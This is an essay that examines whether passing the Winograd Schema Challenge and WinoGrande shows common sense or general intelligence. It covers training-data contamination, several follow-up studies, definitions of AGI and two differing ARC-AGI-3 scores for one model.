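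Another problem with GPT-3's WSC score is that its training data included 132 Winograd schemas, although in a different format from the one OpenAI used for testing. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark problems from the data, but a bug left some in. GPT-3's accuracy was 2.6% lower on the problems that OpenAI's check had not flagged as possible overlaps. OpenAI considered this a small effect, and it is, but GPT-3's score was already below 90%.

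In its commentary on Mollick's post, Blockchain.News cites researchers at the Allen Institute for AI as the source for GPT-3's success in 2020. The Allen Institute's well-known 90.1% score was for RoBERTa, and Sakaguchi and colleagues published it half a year before GPT-3 came out.

Defenders of the tally can argue that naming the wrong model matters little. If the list is meant to show which tests some AI system has passed, PaLM 2 can replace GPT-3 and the Winograd criterion still counts as met. The single system that has to pass all four tests can also be a recent one. GPT-6 Astra, which played Montezuma's Revenge in September 2026, could very likely score 90% on WinoGrande.

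This reply is probably correct, which would make the Winograd criterion a minor obstacle to resolving the question. But it remains an inference from older models until someone publishes a score for the system being judged. Getting that score would take little effort because the development set is so small.

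## Does passing WinoGrande show common sense or general intelligence?

Passing WinoGrande is fairly weak evidence of common sense and much weaker evidence of general intelligence. A system could have plenty of common sense and still be unable to learn a new job.

### Why two of the test's proposers gave up on it

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued for the WSC with Levesque in 2012. Ten years later, they co-wrote a paper with Kocijan and others, though not with Levesque, declaring it defeated. They concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to grade, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

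In April 2011, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test. That is roughly what happened. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built what the paper describes as the first system to do much better than chance.

Their main argument is about the test's method. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to in the trophy sentence, so the proposers assumed that a machine would have to as well. But a model trained on half a trillion words may learn enough about how people write to pick the right noun, and still be unable to use the same facts about size to plan how to load a container.

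Kocijan and colleagues also think the schemas cover too little. Only one deals with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and none deals with ethical questions. The pronoun always refers to a noun in the text, whereas in ordinary speech it may not, as with "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". They concede that language models might well solve schemas on the missing subjects too.

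Several researchers suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to grade explanations. Later models that chose the right noun often could not explain the choice correctly, or even pick the right explanation from a list.

The argument about method still holds, since a right answer doesn't show how a system reached it. The evidence about what models could do is much more dated. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which scores fell considerably after researchers tightened the grading and corrected for clues and leaked knowledge, but they note that the experiments tested only models with supervised training.

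### Pronouns in ordinary text

If Winograd schemas are an especially hard kind of pronoun problem, a system that beats another on them should also beat it on easier ones. Porada and Cheung (2024) tested this in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, using six datasets of ordinary text, such as news, conversations and Wikipedia, and five Winograd-style datasets. They converted every problem to the same form, a pronoun with one correct and one incorrect referent to choose from.

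They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose prompt included 32 solved examples, to Maverick, a smaller system built to work out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Maverick had been trained on OntoNotes, one of the six collections of ordinary text.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Ordinary | 87% | 96% |
| OntoGUM | Ordinary | 84% | 90% |
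| PreCo | Ordinary | 88% | 94% |
| ARRAU | Ordinary | 87% | 90% |
| GAP | Ordinary | 77% | 88% |
| KnowRef-60K | Altered forum posts | 73% | 87% |
| DPR | Winograd-style | 82% | 78% |
| SuperGLUE WSC | Winograd-style | 77% | 73% |
| Original WSC | Winograd-style | 82% | 71% |
| WinoGrande, problems about people | Winograd-style | 80% | 60% |

(The table leaves out the sixth ordinary dataset, which has only 33 problems.)

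Llama beat a specialised system on four of the five Winograd-style sets in the table and lost to it on all five ordinary-text sets. Llama itself scored higher on OntoNotes, an ordinary-text set, than on the WSC (87% against 82%), so its losses don't show that ordinary text was harder for it than Winograd schemas.

Maverick led on OntoNotes partly because it was trained on that dataset. A version trained on PreCo instead scored only 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. But the version trained on OntoNotes also led on the other ordinary datasets, so familiarity with one dataset can't fully explain its performance.

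Porada and Cheung tested whether Llama was overlooking grammar by stating the gender or number of the nouns in the prompt, but accuracy on ARRAU changed by only a point. They suggest instead that Winograd schemas happen to suit language models. The right noun in a schema is the one that fits best in place of the pronoun, and judging which words fit best is close to what these models learn to do in training. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why a test that looked hard to people turned out to be relatively easy for language models.

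The experiment is good evidence that a Winograd score does not measure skill with pronouns in general. It is weaker evidence about whether the score measures common sense, because resolving many ordinary pronouns takes little common sense.

### Reworded problems and wrong labels

Gevers and colleagues reworded the problems in WinoGrande's development set so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. All 18 models they tested did worse on the new versions. The best model, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%, or from about 56% to about 40% after correcting for guessing.

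Memorisation does not seem to be the main cause. Only 22 of the development problems appeared in Llama 1's training data, and the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those. Gevers and colleagues also labelled and reworded 100 problems from the private test set, and Llama 2 70B's score fell from 79% on the originals to 70% on the reworded versions. On 100 problems from the more contaminated WSC, its score fell from 88% to 66%.

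But the rewording also changed how they scored the models. For an original problem, they measured the probability a model assigned to the words after the blank, given each option. In the reworded problems, nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself. They think the change in scoring may explain some of the drop.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether models with high benchmark scores also do well on other tasks that need common sense. They ran 23 downloadable models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks.

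WinoGrande's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.883 with their ranking on a test of whether they can tell when people in a story hold false beliefs (1 would mean the same order). For the reworded WinoGrande, the correlation was only 0.351. If the original mostly measured tricks and the reworded version measured reasoning, the reworded version should have had the higher correlation. This makes the 2025 drop less damaging to WinoGrande than it first looked.

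None of the benchmarks had a reliable positive correlation with tests of indirect requests, presuppositions or the timing of events in a dialogue. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained significant. They had only 23 models, though, so they could easily have missed a real effect, and common-sense scores did help to predict how an unfamiliar family of models would do on several of the eight tasks. The scores improved predictions most for false beliefs and a test of physical plausibility, and less for presuppositions. For three other tasks, they improved predictions on only one of the two measures of performance. A WinoGrande score therefore seems to provide some information about related abilities, but not enough to justify the broad label "common sense".

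Wrong answer keys matter less here than on many other tests. Vendrow et al. (2025) checked 200 problems from the original WSC and found five badly written problems and no wrong labels, as reported in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* On the other 195, the best model of January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made three mistakes. In one problem, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most models wrongly took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. These were real errors, and strange for systems that were also answering graduate-level science questions.

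Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of WinoGrande's 1,267 development problems, about 6%, because they were flawed. Some had grammatical errors, and others were too easy to answer from word associations, so the flaws could raise or lower a score.

### The case that newer models do understand

None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, and there is a good case that pattern-matching explains less and less of what such models can do. A trick that exploits the habits of WinoGrande's writers should fail on a test that other people wrote in another format, so a sceptic has to propose another trick for each new kind of test that a model passes.

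A general language model now outperforms specialised systems on at least one related task, choosing the right dictionary sense of a word in context. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.1%, against 86.1% for the best specialised system. Correcting the answer key raised the language models' scores further, because many of the answers marked wrong were right. Nobody seems to have repeated Porada and Cheung's pronoun experiment with models this strong.

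ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence. It is a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in one of two test setups. In that setup, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It is hard to see how stored word associations could produce that result.

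Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing Winograd schemas with larger tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Current models routinely do both.

This case seems right about the newest models, but it barely depends on WinoGrande. Any belief that Astra has common sense should rest on its performance on long, unfamiliar tasks. The same WinoGrande score from a 2022 model fine-tuned on 40,000 similar problems would justify much less confidence. ARC-AGI-3 is also limited as evidence of common sense, because its games mainly test reasoning and deliberately avoid most everyday knowledge.

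### From four tests to general intelligence

Passing WinoGrande alone was never enough to meet the criteria of Metaculus's weak-AGI question, which requires a system to pass four tests. It is harder to say whether passing all four would show general intelligence.

David Mathers argued in an online exchange that they would not, and that the same is true of the tests in Metaculus's stronger question, number 5121. All the tasks are quite short. A system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most knowledge workers, because it might lose track of what it was doing in work that lasts for days or weeks. Mathers also saw a risk that a very powerful system might exist for some time before anyone gave it these particular tests.

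Mathers also complained that it is unclear whether forecasters are predicting the written conditions or their own idea of AGI. At the time, the medians were 2027 for weak AGI and 2032 for the stronger question. The other participant thought these dates were far too early for the conditions as written, which still included the limit on SAT exams in the training data. This person replied that forecasters on a site like Metaculus ought to read the conditions and predict those, and that going by a general feeling about AI would be a serious failing.

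The two positions are compatible, since one is about what forecasters do and the other about what they should do. If Mathers is right about what forecasters do, the reply makes things worse for anyone who uses the forecasts, because a median date would then mix predictions of two different events in unknown proportions. The other participant also agreed that the questions do not fully match AGI, partly because people use the term in several ways.

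With fixed conditions, nobody can quietly raise the standard after a system meets it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complain that the term AGI is "a constantly moving goalpost" and that people revise its meaning whenever AI masters another skill. A written threshold is also useful, even if its name is misleading, because it lets people compare forecasts from different years and check afterwards who was right.

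The Winograd test's proposers offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, but two of them rejected it after machines passed. Although this looks like moving the goalposts, it was reasonable because critics had raised the objection years earlier. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the challenge without getting any closer to understanding. In 2012 the AI researcher Craig Boutilier asked the proposers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Keeping the threshold fixed would have prevented an unfair change of standard without improving the test.

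### Two later definitions

Question 5121 sets four harder conditions:

- **Knowledge:** at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 90% on average.
- **Programming:** at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a dataset called APPS, with one attempt at each.
- **Conversation:** a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
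- **Robotics:** assembling a complicated model car from instructions written for people.

Like WinoGrande, the two dataset conditions have become easier for models to meet. Vendrow and colleagues reported that accuracy on MMLU had passed 90% by early 2025, although an average does not show whether a model reached 75% in every subject. APPS scores for recent models are hard to find, but today's best models can very likely solve most interview problems. No public demonstration seems to have met the robotics condition, and someone would have to organise the long Turing test. Mathers pointed out that a system that could do all knowledge work but not control a robot would not meet the question's conditions, but would still transform the economy.

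Dan Hendrycks led the teams that made MMLU and APPS. In October 2025, he and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that relies much less on fixed datasets. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

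"A Definition of AGI" scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% means general intelligence. GPT-4 had scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, 2.5 points below the Metaculus threshold. If the paper's definition is even roughly right, a system can nearly pass WinoGrande with little more than a quarter of what general intelligence requires.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, which counts for 2 of the 100 points. One sample question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Gary Marcus co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kocijan and colleagues, who found little evidence that language models could reason consistently with common sense. The two judgments don't strictly conflict, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat common sense as background knowledge and score reasoning separately, and GPT-4 got 0 out of 10 for reasoning.

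Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total score can mislead. A system that can't store new memories could still score 90%, but it would be badly impaired in practice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for that ability. The researchers recommend publishing all ten scores, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable.

Their definition describes tasks and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, which keeps the definition from going out of date as WinoGrande did. The disadvantage is that two graders can give the same system different scores, while a forecasting question needs one answer that everyone accepts.

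### One model, two scores

Even a single fixed test can leave room for disagreement. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, published two headline results for GPT-6 Astra on that test, 99.9% and 62.7%.

In the standard setup, Astra carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. In the second setup, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, the system also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so a fair comparison needs the whole set:

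| Effort setting | Standard setup | OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum setting the choice of setup is worth 36 points, and at the low setting it is worth 80.

ARC Prize considers the two setups to measure different things and will publish results from both from now on. The standard setup tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The other setup shows what a model can do with the tools its maker intended. It is arguably closer to how people play, because people do not forget their reasoning between moves.

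ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Suppose a forecasting question had required "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying a setup, much as the Winograd criterion doesn't specify a format. Astra would have passed in one setup and failed in the other, and somebody would have had to decide which result counted.
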